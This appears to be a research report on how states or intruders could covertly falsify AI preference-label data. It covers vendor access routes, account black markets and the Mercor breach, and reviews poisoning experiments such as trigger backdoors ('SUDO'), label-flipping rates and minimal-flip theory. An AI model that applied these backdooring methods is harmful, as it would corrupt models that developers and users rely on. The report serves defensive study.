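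The number of people who would know about the scheme is a stronger safeguard. If each of them has a 1% chance per year of revealing it, independently of the others, a secret shared by 5 people has a 95% chance of lasting a year. With 60 people, the size of Sapien's staff in China, the chance is 55%, and with 300 it is 5%. The 1% is an assumption, and the true figure is probably lower where the penalty is prison, but with any similar figure the chance of keeping the secret falls quickly as more people know it.

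The calculation counts only people who understand the purpose of their work. Labelers follow instructions about which answers count as good, and they are told few of the reasons. An instruction to prefer "neutral" answers on disputed borders would look like any other guideline, but labelers would find it bizarre to be told to approve flawed code whenever a certain project name appears, and they would talk about it. A government could therefore keep an effort to give a model an open political slant secret more easily than an effort to plant a trigger.

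Managers at the top of the contracting chain usually know whose model a project serves, so not knowing the customer would do little to hinder a government that works through them. A government that can reach only subcontractors or labelers would have to slant all the labels on its chosen subject and accept that some will go to models it doesn't care about. That would work for an open slant in one language, but it would waste effort in an attack on one company's model.

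A government may also have easier options. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, lists outsourced labeling operations, compromised vendors and agents placed inside contractors among the ways to poison a model, but none of its four main cases involves any of these. The one state-linked case is the Pravda network, which is tied to Russia and spreads slanted material on the open web, including Wikipedia, where developers may collect it for training. This needs no help from a vendor. Its weakness is that web text is used mostly in pre-training, before the labelers' work shapes how the model answers.

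### One office or many freelancers

How a vendor organizes its work affects secrecy as much as the country it works in does. In the office that Feng and Cao visited, rows of people sat silently at their screens under one management. A supervisor there can change the instructions for the whole room with one message. Reviewers can correct the labels of anyone who doesn't follow them, so a few honest workers make little difference. The employees also depend on the firm for their wages. If the office supplies all the judgments on an item, there are no outside judgments to contradict them.

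Freelancers who work from home are harder to direct than office workers. A government would have to learn their names, probably from the vendor, then approach them one at a time, and anyone who refused would know about the request. It also could not be sure that those who agreed would be assigned the relevant tasks. But a platform has a few people who write the instructions and approve the work for thousands of freelancers. Pressuring one of them could have much the same effect as pressuring an office supervisor, unless the developer writes the instructions itself and checks what the labelers receive.

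The table compares the routes. The numbers of people are rough judgments, since no documented case exists to count from.

| Route | Who must cooperate | How many would know the purpose | What trace remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to a vendor's management | An executive and whoever writes the instructions | About 3 to 10 | Changed instructions, messages between managers, a shift in the vendor's labels on one subject |
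| Order to a supervisor or head of quality in one office | That person, while the labelers follow instructions | 1 to 3 | Corrections that all go one way, and labels that differ from other offices' on the same items |
| Orders to freelancers one by one | Every labeler in the coalition, and perhaps someone at the vendor who supplies names | All of them, from dozens to hundreds | Messages, payments, and people who refused |
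| Voting control of a vendor | Managers whom the owner appoints | About 3 to 10 | Share registers, board appointments, new staff with access to customers' projects |
| Pressure from a large customer | An executive who fears losing the contract | 2 to 5 | Correspondence, and accounts that show dependence on one customer |
| No order, only labelers' fear of the law | Nobody | Nobody | A steady lean on political subjects among labelers in one country |

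## False identities, bought accounts and break-ins at vendors

A government with no labelers on its territory and no stake in a vendor would have to gain access by deception. It could have its own people work under false names, rent other people's accounts, or break into a vendor's systems and change labels or instructions there. Reporters, researchers and vendors have documented all three kinds of access, but none of them has reported a state using it to falsify labels. Where the motive is known, it was mainly financial.

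### The trade in Outlier accounts

Outlier, Scale AI's platform, pays labelers the going rate in their own countries, so an account registered in Canada earns far more than one registered in India. This difference has created a black market in accounts, which two reporters investigated in *Scams and Shadow Workers* for AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies the effects of automated systems. Sellers advertise in Facebook groups and close deals on WhatsApp, where one group had about 1,000 members. Some customers buy an account outright. In other deals, the owner keeps the account, someone in a poorer country does the work, and the two split the pay. The reporters also saw offers for accounts on similar platforms, including CrowdGen and Prolific.

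The reporters tested the market under two invented names. One was "Bartolome", who had a Spanish phone number and Spanish papers. They joined a WhatsApp group as Bartolome, and a man there with a Kenyan number asked to open an Outlier account in that name. The reporters stopped when Outlier asked for a photo ID, so they did not learn whether it would have approved the account. The man claimed to get ten false accounts a day ready for work. That would be 3,650 a year, more than half the number of people who labeled Nvidia's preference data, but he had an obvious reason to exaggerate.

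Bartolome also tried to buy an account. A seller wanted $70 for one that he said paid $35 an hour. After receiving the money, he asked for another $30, which the reporters paid, and then for $50, which they refused. They never got the account.

In the other test, "Tudor", supposedly a Romanian with an Outlier account, advertised for someone to work on it in return for 40% of the earnings. A man in India instead offered to sell him an Indian account for $25, a low price because few people want to work at Indian rates. Six people in Kenya were interested in the job. One said he already worked on a Canadian account for 50% of the earnings, and showed the reporters that account, which he had used the week before. Another had images from an Italian account, with dates and project names. A third, who said Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts for fraud, offered a whole team of workers.

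The reporters never controlled a working account or submitted a label. Their best evidence is what the Kenyan workers showed them, which makes it very likely that some people work on accounts registered to someone else in another country. How common this is remains unknown.

Tudor was a stranger with money and no contacts, much as a government's agent would be, and he found experienced workers with one advertisement. At these prices, a hundred accounts would cost about $10,000, which a state could easily afford. But he did not ask anyone to give false answers. The man with the Canadian account said that poor work got accounts suspended, so he would have had a reason to refuse, or at least to charge more. The sellers also make bad accomplices for a secret scheme. One of them cheated his customer, several described their business to a stranger within a few messages, and another member of the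 WhatsApp group invited Bartolome to join a credit card fraud.

AlgorithmWatch asked Outlier whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the work. A spokesperson did not answer directly, but said that every contributor must pass identity verification and that the company monitors behavior for signs of fraud, investigates suspicious accounts and closes them where necessary. The 40 blocked accounts suggest that these checks catch people, and an American student in Germany who works for Outlier told the reporters that it had begun banning many more.

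### Why the account's country is weak evidence

Verification at sign-up ties an account to a real person with an address, a phone number and a tax record. If the owner rents the account out, those details remain true, but the vendor doesn't know who is doing the work. The owner may live in Canada, the person who manages the account in Kenya and the worker in a third country. Any of them may take orders from a government without the vendor's records showing it.

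A list based on sign-up records probably counts too many labelers in North America and Western Europe, because people pay for accounts in rich countries and mostly ignore the others. If one in twenty of the American, British and Canadian accounts on the general part of Nvidia's preference data were used by workers in other countries, they would make up about 4% of the total, more than the 2.8% listed in India. The one in twenty is an assumption, and Scale AI may have screened that project more strictly, but even a modest rate of account renting would noticeably change the figures for countries with small shares.

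When three accounts agree that one answer is better, the developer treats this as three independent opinions. If one operator controls 40 accounts, all three opinions may come from the same team or even the same person.

Rented accounts are best suited to work that doesn't require someone who lives in the account's country, such as the mathematics, physics, chemistry and English tasks the Kenyan workers offered. A worker in Nairobi could not pass for long as a judge of Korean or Polish prose. A government can already use its ordinary powers to reach most of the labelers who judge answers in its own language. The account market would give it access to English and technical data, where it may have few labelers of its own and which it would need to reach to plant a trigger in code.

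### North Korea's remote workers

North Korea (officially the DPRK) has shown that a state can place its own people in foreign companies under false names, on a large scale and for years. The fullest account here is *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker*, which two researchers at South Korea's National Security Research Institute wrote for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The paper cites an estimate that these workers earn between $350 million and $800 million a year, as of 2024, but gives no headcount. If the average job paid $100,000 a year, that income would correspond to roughly 3,500 to 8,000 jobs, although one worker may hold several and some of the money may come from theft.

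Since about 2017 the workers have applied for remote programming jobs and joined freelance platforms with forged identities and résumés. At first most worked from China and Russia, but since 2020 the state has also sent them to countries including Laos, the United Arab Emirates, Nigeria and Tanzania. They depend on accomplices in the United States, Japan, Ukraine and elsewhere, who forge identities, look after the laptops employers send, and move the money. The state manages the whole operation, and the workers change their methods soon after each round of sanctions.

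The main purpose is to earn foreign currency, which UN sanctions have made scarce. Some of the workers have also stolen confidential data from employers, set up hidden access for later use, threatened to leak files after being dismissed, and taken hundreds of millions of dollars in assets from cryptocurrency companies. A government that already has people in ordinary jobs can give them new orders, so a worker who has spent a year producing good labels for the wages would be well placed to start producing false ones.

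CSIS discusses programmers, defense contractors, government suppliers and cryptocurrency companies, but it does not mention data labeling or name any labeling vendor. North Koreans may have worked as labelers without it becoming public, since employers who admit to hiring one risk lawsuits and lost customers. But an operation run for money has little reason to prefer labeling. Mercor's average of about $133 a day comes to some $33,000 over 250 working days, well below what an American company pays a programmer.

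The workers had been active since at least 2017, but most governments did not respond in earnest until around 2024. In March of that year the United States began an initiative to find and shut down the places where accomplices kept employers' laptops, and prosecutions and sanctions followed. Also in 2024, a cybersecurity company caught a suspected North Korean worker trying to get into its systems, gave the evidence to the FBI and published an account of its own hiring process. The successes CSIS describes came mostly from tracing accomplices, equipment and money. Labelers on a platform usually work on their own computers, so an investigator would have no company laptop to trace.

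North Korea's example also weakens the argument that a scheme involving hundreds of people will soon leak. Everybody in this operation knows who the employer is, and foreign governments have known about it for years. It continues because companies can't tell which of their workers belong to it. Few states have that much control over their citizens abroad, though, and a state that wanted to falsify labels for political reasons would probably rather have a few dozen people in the right project than thousands across the economy.

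### The break-in at Mercor

A government that broke into a vendor's systems would not need any labelers. The best-documented break-in at a vendor, Mercor, began with LiteLLM, a free software library that developers use to connect their programs to AI services. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), these were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI, the main public repository for Python software, blocked them. They searched a victim's computers for passwords and access keys, including those for databases and cloud storage, and sent them to the attackers. Mercor was one of the companies that had installed a malicious version.

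Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that security researchers had attributed the attack on LiteLLM to a group called TeamPCP. Lapsus$, a group that specializes in extortion, then claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of data from Mercor. It published samples that appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks attacks for security staff, the claimed haul included 939 gigabytes of source code. Mercor released its own findings on June 25 in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to the affected contractors, and in a public statement.

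| | What the attackers or unconfirmed reports claimed | What Mercor confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Lapsus$ had Mercor's data | An intruder had access to some systems between March 24 and 30 |
| Amount taken | Up to 4 terabytes | The intruder downloaded data, but Mercor gave no amount |
| Contractors | Personal profiles and interview videos | Sensitive information about a "very limited subset" of nearly five million experts |
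| Customers | Datasets and details of secret projects | A "very limited" effect on customers' information |
| Changed labels or instructions | No claim | No statement either way |

Mercor (2026) said the effect on customers was limited because many of them have the work done on their own platforms. It remains unclear whether the intruder got much of the labeled data. Kannegieter made the same point shortly after the breach in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, written for the newsletter ChinaTalk, and worried mainly about copying. He reported an alleged asking price of $1 million for the data, and noted that Mercor was then paying its contractors more than that every day. He expected Chinese developers to try to get the data, and he raised the possibility, which he called speculative, that more skilled hackers had also been in Mercor's systems.

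Meta quickly paused its projects with Mercor. Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor after $10 billion Silicon Valley* relayed a WIRED report that the pause was indefinite and that other large developers were reconsidering their contracts. A Meta spokesperson confirmed the pause to the Wall Street Journal on April 23, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). Meta later said it had ended the work after a security review, teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reported. Mercor's statement that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it is hard to reconcile with Meta's account, unless Mercor doesn't count Meta among them.

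The breach did little visible harm to Mercor's value. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, reported in July that the company was discussing a $20 billion valuation with investors, twice its valuation in October. Customers who would drop a vendor for knowingly selling false labels may well forgive one that was broken into, so concern for its reputation gives a vendor less reason to guard against intruders than against corrupt managers.

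### Stealing data and altering it

An intruder needs only read access to copy a vendor's labels, which is enough for thieves who want a ransom. A government that wanted to change a model would also need write access to the place where the vendor stores the labels, and would have to alter them before the developer collects the data for training.

The Mercor case shows that strangers could spend up to a week inside a leading vendor's systems and carry data away, but not that they could have altered any labels. Altering labels is plausible because this kind of malware steals passwords, and a stolen password gives the thief its owner's permissions. The program that records labelers' answers in a database must be able to write there, so anyone with its password could too. Neither Mercor nor LiteLLM has said publicly which passwords the intruder got from Mercor or what those passwords gave access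 to. Mercor's statement that it had no evidence of fraudulent use referred to its experts' personal data, not to the labels.

When labelers work on a customer's own platform, an intruder in Mercor's systems would not have found their labels there to change. But if the exposed systems included Mercor's records of who had passed its interviews or who belonged on a project, the intruder might have been able to alter those records.

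If an intruder did get write access, the attack would take far fewer people than a coalition of labelers would, perhaps a handful of hackers and nobody at the vendor. The intruder could change every judgment on an item, so that all three or five labelers seemed to agree on the false answer. Each altered label would carry the account number of an honest labeler with a good record, who would probably never look at it again. The developer could find the change by comparing the delivered labels with a copy saved when the labelers submitted them, but only if the vendor had kept that copy somewhere the intruder could not reach.

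Attackers exploited the same weak point again on October 21, 2026, when they got LiteLLM's own release system to build, sign and publish another malicious version, despite the precautions added after March. According to LiteLLM (2026), this version stole passwords and loaded tools that let an attacker run programs on the victim's computers. Someone who can run programs on a computer can often change its files as well as copy them. LiteLLM's incident reports don't list any labeling vendor among the victims.

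A break-in that only steals data could also help a government with the other covert routes. PYMNTS reported that contractors have filed at least seven class actions against Mercor, alleging that the breach exposed interview recordings, facial data and screenshots of their computers. Mercor disputes the claims. If the allegations are true, whoever holds the data knows the names and faces of people who train AI models, and could approach, pressure or impersonate them. Vendors collect much of this material to keep impostors out, and privacy advocates object to identity checks partly because of that collection.

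### Changing the instructions instead of the labels

If outsiders can edit a project's instructions, they may not need to change any labels themselves. In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI ran projects for Google, Meta and xAI through Google Docs that anyone with the link could open and, in some cases, edit. Ticong (2025) summarized the findings in *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files Through ‘Incredibly Janky’ Document*. The reporters reviewed 85 documents with thousands of pages, including at least seven confidential manuals on weaknesses in Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and how contractors should correct them. Other files described at least ten xAI projects, one with 700 prompts for improving conversation.

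Scale did not report that anyone had tampered with a document, and neither did Business Insider's reporters, as far as Ticong relays their findings. It is also unclear whether the Bard manuals were among the editable files. Scale said it was investigating and had switched off public sharing of documents from its systems. Still, for some time an outsider with a link could have changed some of the material that Scale's projects relied on, without a password and without knowing anyone at the company.

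Suppose that one in a hundred of the 18,638 comparisons in the general part of Nvidia's data, or about 186, concerned some disputed territory. Labelers who wanted to reverse those results would have to be assigned those comparisons and then supply at least two of the three to five judgments on each, more than 370 false labels in all. One sentence added to the labeling instructions, telling labelers to mark down answers that "take sides" by citing a court ruling, could slant nearly all of the judgments. The labelers would be acting in good faith, and their agreement rate might even rise because they would all be following the same rule.

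A changed instruction is easier to discover than a changed label, though, because it is written in plain language and read by project managers, reviewers and hundreds of labelers. Google Docs keeps earlier versions, so a suspicious manager could see what had changed and when. Labelers who had started under the old wording would notice reviewers marking the same answer differently, and some would ask about it. A slight change in wording on a political subject might still last for the rest of the project, especially if the developer never compared the document that labelers saw with the one it had approved.

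Some of the exposed spreadsheets listed contractors by private email address and labeled them "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating". Contractors told Business Insider that some of these spreadsheets could also be edited. If managers used such a list to decide who stayed on a project, an outsider could have had honest labelers removed or kept banned ones in. Someone who only read the lists would still have learned the names and email addresses of thousands of labelers, and which of them Scale already suspected of cheating.

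## How many false preference labels change a model

Since 2023, several research teams have poisoned preference data and trained their own models on it to measure how many labels an attacker, such as a government, would have to falsify to change a model. Their results range from 0.3% to 50% of the labels, depending mostly on the behavior the attacker wants and how freely the attacker can choose which labels to falsify.

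### Flipping labels and adding comparisons

An attacker can flip labels or add comparisons. Flipping a label changes only which answer is marked as better, so anyone paid to compare answers can do it. To add a comparison, the attacker must also supply the text, for example a preferred answer that praises a company. A labeler who only picks between two finished answers can't do that, but someone who writes answers for the project could, as could a manager or intruder who can edit the vendor's files. An outsider could also slip comparisons into a public dataset that developers download.

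Two teams studied the effect of flipping labels alone. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (2024), Wu, Wang and colleagues tried to make a reward model score one particular answer above the others. In *RLHFPoison* (2023), Wang, Wu and colleagues tried to make a language model give longer answers, using a method called RankPoison to choose which labels to flip.

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) lets the labeler write the prompt as well as rank the model's two answers, so she can put a trigger in the prompt. The paper uses data that Anthropic collected this way, with one person writing each prompt and choosing between the answers. Labelers who receive finished comparisons, as in Nvidia's preference data, could not plant a trigger this way. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues,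 2025) tests the same kind of trigger on DPO, and also tests flipping labels without one.

The remaining two teams changed the text of the answers. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added comparisons that favored answers praising or criticizing a chosen target, such as Pfizer or refugees. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) had a language model rewrite preferred answers to mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration, and they added a trigger to the prompts. In a second test, they left the answers unchanged and flipped the labels on prompts with the trigger.

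The table lists the experiments roughly in order of publication. Model sizes are in billions of parameters (B), and rates are shares of the preference data.

| Experiment | Models and training | Data | Poisoning rate | Effect | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Llama 2, 7B and 13B, RLHF | About 42,500 Anthropic comparisons on harmlessness | 0.5% for the reward model, 5% for the language model | Harmful answers to prompts with the trigger | Safe behavior without the trigger |
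| Wang and colleagues, RankPoison | LLaMA 7B, RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness labels | 5% | Answers 36% longer on average | Harmful answers rose from 7.4% to 9.9% |
| Wu and colleagues | LLaMA 7B, RLHF | 30,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.3% for the reward model, 1% after RLHF | The target answer won about 100% and 93% of the time | Almost no loss of accuracy |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | FLAN-T5 11B, a simple form of RLHF | 349,000 Reddit comparisons, 44,000 from Anthropic | 1% and 4.6% | Success in 18 of 24 attempts | Some models named the target in nearly every answer |
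| Fu and colleagues | 21 models up to 14B, DPO | Anthropic comparisons, UltraFeedback | 3% and 5% | Mentions of the target rose by 1 to 82 points, depending on the model | Usually under 2% change without the trigger |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma, 7B, DPO | The same Anthropic harmlessness data | With a trigger, 0.5% chosen or 4–5% random; without one, 25% chosen or 50% random | Harmful answers | Less harmful answers without the trigger |

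### Why the reward model changes before the language model

Rando and Tramèr picked a random share of the Anthropic comparisons, added the word "SUDO" to the end of each prompt, and flipped the label to favor the more harmful answer. They measured accuracy as how often the trained reward model scored the safer of two answers higher. An unpoisoned 7B model did so 73% of the time. With 0.5% of the comparisons (212) poisoned, accuracy on prompts ending in "SUDO" fell to 42.5%. It was 28% with 5% poisoned and 27% with 10% poisoned. Accuracy on prompts without "SUDO" stayed at about 74%, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have detected the poisoning.

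A reward model that reversed every judgment would score 27% (100 minus 73). Poisoning 5% of the data therefore reversed the model almost completely when the trigger was present, while poisoning 0.5% left it slightly less accurate than a coin toss.

The researchers then trained language models with these reward models and tested them on 224 prompts, with and without the trigger. At rates up to 4%, the language models answered as safely as before. At 5%, the models began to follow harmful requests that contained the trigger, and at 10% the effect was stronger. The 7B and 13B models became vulnerable at the same rate.

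The tenfold difference arises because false labels train the reward model directly but affect the language model only through the reward model's scores. In RLHF, the language model learns only from answers it writes itself, so it has to write a harmful answer before the poisoned reward model can score that answer highly. A model that already tends to refuse probably won't do that often. The poisoning rate also sets how many prompts carry the trigger during the language model's training. At 0.5%, only one prompt in 200 does, and on those prompts the reward model doesn't clearly score harmful answers higher.

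Nearly reversing the reward model wasn't enough to change the language model, which still behaved safely when 4% of the labels were false and the reward model's accuracy had fallen to 30%. The attack needed fewer false labels when Rando and Tramèr ran the reinforcement learning stage for two passes over the prompts instead of one. The trigger then worked with 3% false labels, though less well than with 5%. They also suggest that RLHF resists poisoning because it has to cope with honest labelers who often disagree.

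When the attack succeeded, RLHF made the trigger work even on subjects that the poisoned comparisons had never covered. This did not happen in models that only imitated the poisoned preferred answers, without reinforcement learning. The attack needed fewer labels when the team poisoned only prompts about murder, where 3% was enough, but the trigger then had little effect on other harmful subjects.

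Rando and Tramèr concluded in 2023 that a 5% rate was probably impractical for a real attacker. Their result also depends on the developer reusing the labelers' prompts in the reinforcement learning stage. If the developer used other prompts, the trigger would never appear in that stage, and the attack would probably need more labels or fail.

### What honest labels contradict

Harmful behavior without a trigger was far harder to produce. Pathmanathan and colleagues had to flip 25% of the labels, chosen for their influence, to match the effect of flipping 50% at random. When half the labels are flipped at random, the honest and false ones cancel out, so the data no longer favors safe answers. The researchers call the 25% rate impractical.

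Baumgärtner and colleagues made a model's answers openly slanted with far fewer false comparisons. They used PaLM 2, a Google language model, to write answers that resembled the original preferred answers but mentioned the target favorably or unfavorably. They added 3,500 comparisons containing these answers to the Reddit data (1%) and 2,000 to the Anthropic data (4.6%), and trained a reward model on the result. Their language model then wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and they trained it on the one the reward model scored highest. They repeated this three times.

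The poisoned reward models preferred the slanted answers to the original good ones in 80% to 95% of comparisons, but judged ordinary comparisons as accurately as before. After three rounds, 18 of the 24 language models mentioned their target in the intended tone in at least 10% of answers, and the share was rising.

Praise was easier to teach than criticism. When trained to praise a target, ten of the twelve models did so in at least 95% of their answers. When trained to criticize one, five models did so in 3% or fewer. A government might therefore find it easier to make a model praise the government than attack a rival. But a model that praised Shell in every answer would quickly alarm its users. To be useful, the slant would have to appear only where it is relevant, and the team left that problem to later research.

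The gap between 25% and 1% is most likely due to the number of honest labels that contradict the attack. In data about harmlessness, nearly every honest label counts against harmful answers, and the false labels have to outweigh those labels. An attack about Coca-Cola faces less opposition because hardly any honest labels in a general dataset concern the brand. An attack that uses a trigger has the same advantage, since no honest labeler has judged an answer to a prompt that contains the trigger.

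Two other results fit this explanation. Wang and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels toward answers with more exclamation marks, which honest labelers probably have no firm views about. After RLHF, exclamation marks appeared at a rate of 76%, against 1.7% for the unpoisoned model. Fu and colleagues found that the effect depends heavily on the trigger. In Llama 3 8B, poisoned answers mentioned Tesla 5.6 points more often when the trigger was "What do you think?", and 94 points more often when it was "energy saving mode". Ordinary phrases probably occur in many honest comparisons too, which weakens their link to the planted behavior. The unusual phrases that work best would also be easier for a reviewer to spot.

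Claims about a disputed border fall somewhere between Coca-Cola and harmful requests. Labelers elsewhere may know the subject and contradict the false labels, but there may be few of them. Suppose again that 186 comparisons in a dataset concern the territory. If the honest labelers are indifferent, flipping 5% of the comparisons, about 9, might have some effect. If they reliably prefer the accurate answer, the government might need to flip 25% to 50%, or 47 to 93. None of these teams flipped labels on a narrow political subject, so these numbers are guesses, but even the highest is far below the thousands of labels that a general attack would need.

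A labeler who only judges answers also depends on the language model to write the kind of answer she wants to reward. Baumgärtner and colleagues poisoned the preference labels and the demonstrations together, then estimated the effect of each alone. They estimated that poisoning only the preference labels would probably work if the unpoisoned language model already mentioned the target in more than 5.3% of its answers. For an attack that poisoned only the demonstrations to work, the reward model would have to prefer the slanted answer more than 82.8% of the time, which an honestly trained one rarely does.

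These thresholds are rough because they come from one model and six targets. The first would protect a model against product placement in unrelated answers, but it gives little protection on a disputed border. A model asked about the border will write about it, and some of its answers will lean toward one side even without false labels.

### How the effect grows with the poisoning rate

Fu and colleagues varied the rate from 0.01% to 5% and fitted a line to the logarithm of how often the model mentioned the target when the trigger was present. For Tesla and Llama 3 8B they got

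log f = 143.37 × r − 7.41

where f is the share of answers that mention Tesla, r is the poisoning rate as a fraction, and log is the natural logarithm. Each additional percentage point of poisoned data multiplies the mentions by 4.2 (e raised to 1.43). With no poisoning, the equation gives 0.06% of answers. It gives 0.25% at a rate of 1%, 4.5% at 3%, and 79% at 5%.

The team reads this as a warning that even a tiny amount of poisoned data can change a model substantially, but the equation supports that less well than it first appears to. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, it predicts 15% more mentions than usual, but the target would still appear in fewer than one answer in a thousand. On this model and target, most of the change comes between 3% and 5%. The trigger began to work in a similar range in the RLHF experiment, although the attack and the training method were different.

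The equation also doesn't hold generally. For Trump and the same model, at a rate of 3%, the fitted line predicts that 189% of answers mention him, which is impossible. The fit is also much looser, with an R-squared of 0.71 against 0.97 for Tesla. For Tesla and Qwen 1.5 14B, the line predicts about 6% at the same rate, while the main experiment measured an increase of 65 points. A developer could fit such a curve to its own training, but shouldn't reuse these numbers.

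At a 3% poisoning rate, the average rise in mentions of the four targets varied widely across the 21 models, from 0.7 points for Yi 1.5 9B to 82 points for Qwen 1.5 14B. In the second test, the team flipped labels to make models worse in one respect whenever the trigger appeared. Helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points, but honesty fell by at most 12. The attack also spread to triggers the models had never seen. When the team poisoned comparisons marked with the years 2024 and 2025 and left those marked 2022 and 2023 unaltered, the models also became unhelpful on prompts marked 2026 and 2027. An attacker who could edit prompts might use this to make a model misbehave only after its release.

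### Random flips and chosen flips

The lowest rate in the table comes from Wu and colleagues, who flipped 0.3% of the labels, or about 90 out of 30,000. They chose as their target the answer that an honestly trained reward model scored lowest, then flipped the labels on comparisons in which the losing answer resembled it. A reward model trained on the altered labels scored the target above nearly every other answer.

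This worked so well because the dataset contains many identical or nearly identical answers to a limited set of prompts, so a few flips on copies of the target had almost the same effect as flips on the target itself. The team ran this experiment only once, because of the cost, and it tested promoting one answer, so it gives little evidence about teaching a model a general habit. When they continued through RLHF with a randomly chosen target, a 1% rate made the language model choose the target answer 93% of the time, up from less than 1%. Learning one answer is probably easier than learning a rule for every prompt, which would explain why this needed a lower rate of false labels than the universal trigger did.

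A developer could remove near-identical answers from the preference data, or limit their number, which would take away the property that let 90 labels have such a large effect.

Flipping 5% of the preference labels lengthened a model's answers more when the labels were chosen carefully than when they were chosen at random. For their RankPoison attack, Wang and colleagues took the comparisons in which the longer answer had lost, removed those that a reward model trained on honest labels rated as important for safety, and flipped the ones with the largest difference in length. The average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens (pieces of words), and 73% of answers were longer than the unpoisoned model's. When they instead flipped labels at random among the comparisons in which the longer answer had lost, the average was 74 tokens and 57% of answers were longer.

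That simpler method is closer to what a labeler could do, because anyone can see which of two answers is longer. It added about half as much length as the carefully chosen flips but did more incidental damage. The share of harmful answers in safety tests rose from 7.4% to 13.7%, compared with 9.9% for the chosen flips. Choosing the flips didn't require an honest reward model, because a publicly available classifier for harmful text worked about as well, but the team did assume access to the whole dataset.

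Choosing which labels to flip made a larger difference in DPO than in RLHF. Pathmanathan and colleagues trained a model on the honest data, ranked the comparisons by how confidently the model agreed with the label, and flipped the ones at the top. Reversing these labels moves the scores furthest, and DPO applies the resulting change directly to the language model. With RLHF, Rando and Tramèr found no consistent advantage in choosing the clearest cases.

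With the trigger, flipping 0.5% of labels chosen in this way had about the same effect as flipping 4% at random. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of Llama 2 7B's answers on a scale of 1 to 5, and after five passes over the data the ratings were 3.42 for the chosen flips and 3.43 for the random ones. By an honest reward model's scores, the chosen flips were somewhat less effective. After two passes, flipping the chosen 0.5% had almost no effect (2.09, against 1.99 for random flips at the same rate), so a developer that trains for one or two passes would be better protected.

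In 2023, it seemed that an attacker had to falsify 5% of the labels to plant a working trigger. If the developer uses DPO and the attacker can choose which labels to falsify, 0.5% may be enough. But the most effective labels differ from model to model. Those for Llama 2 hardly overlapped with those for Mistral or Gemma, and Mistral and Gemma shared only 22% of their top 0.5%. An attacker who used one model to choose labels for an attack on another would lose much of the advantage.

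### The fewest flips that could work

Experiments show that a particular attack works, but a better one might need fewer labels. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2026) set out to calculate the minimum number needed. They assume the attacker is a labeler who knows the entire dataset but can set only the labels, not the prompts or answers.

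They start from a simple reward model. A network turns each prompt and answer into a list of n numbers, called features, and the score is a weighted sum of these. Only the weights change during training. For comparison i, let x_i be the features of answer A minus those of answer B, and let p_i be the share of labelers who prefer A. Training ends at the weights w for which

Σ x_i × sigmoid(w · x_i) = Σ x_i × p_i

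where Σ adds up all the comparisons. The labels appear only in the sum on the right, so two different sets of labels that give the same sum also give the same reward model. The attacker can therefore first decide which reward model she wants, then search for the set of labels that produces it with the fewest changes. The search is a standard optimization problem that a computer solves easily.

Suppose length is the only feature, and answer A is longer than answer B by 1 unit in two comparisons and by 4 units in a third. Four people judge each comparison, and one of the four prefers the longer answer every time. A naive attacker changes two votes to the longer answer in each of the first two comparisons. That raises both shares from 25% to 75%, and raises the sum of each length difference times its vote share by 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. A better attacker changes one vote in the third comparison, which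 raises its share by 25 points and the sum by 4 × 0.25 = 1, so one false label has the same effect on the sum as the naive attacker's four.

The team also derived a minimum for the total change in the shares that an attack must make. They start with the changes a known attack makes and keep only the part that affects the sum, which mathematicians call a projection. If e is this projection, with one value e_i for each comparison, the minimum is Σ e_i² divided by the largest absolute value of e_i. In the example, this gives 0.25, which is exactly one vote in four on one comparison. In general, the minimum can be lower than what an attack achieves.

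Kusaka and colleagues can convert any known label-flipping attack into one that has the same effect with the same number of false labels or fewer, so the rates in the earlier experiments may overstate what an informed attacker needs. The reduction is greatest when a dataset has many more comparisons than the reward model has features, because many different sets of false labels can then have the same effect. More features make a reward model harder to attack. Llama 2 7B has 4,096 features, so the 42,500 Anthropic comparisons provide about ten per feature, enough to give an attacker many such sets to choose from.

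The calculation is idealized. It allows the share of labelers who prefer an answer to change by any amount, but that share can only be 0 or 1 when one person judges each comparison. Developers also usually train the whole network, so the features change and the result depends partly on where training started.

An ordinary labeler judges only the comparisons she receives, which makes an attack harder than in the calculation. The minimum still holds, because limiting her choices can't reduce the number of false labels an attack needs, but the most efficient attacks may be unavailable to her. In the example, a coalition without access to the third comparison needs four false labels. If it receives only the first comparison, even a unanimous vote raises the sum by only 0.75, so the attack fails however many people join. The theory therefore gives developers a worst case and overestimates what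 a group of labelers with randomly assigned tasks could do.

Consider a coalition that supplies 5% of the labels in the Anthropic data, with one label per comparison and tasks assigned at random. It would judge about 2,127 comparisons, including about 11 of the 212 most useful in the whole dataset. It could still flip the 212 most useful of its own comparisons (the top tenth), which would presumably work better than flipping 212 at random. But it would have to guess which those are, because it would not have trained a model on everybody else's labels. None of these teams measured that intermediate case for a language model. Wu and colleagues tested attackers with partial knowledge of the data, but only in simulated robots and Atari games, and success fell fairly slowly.

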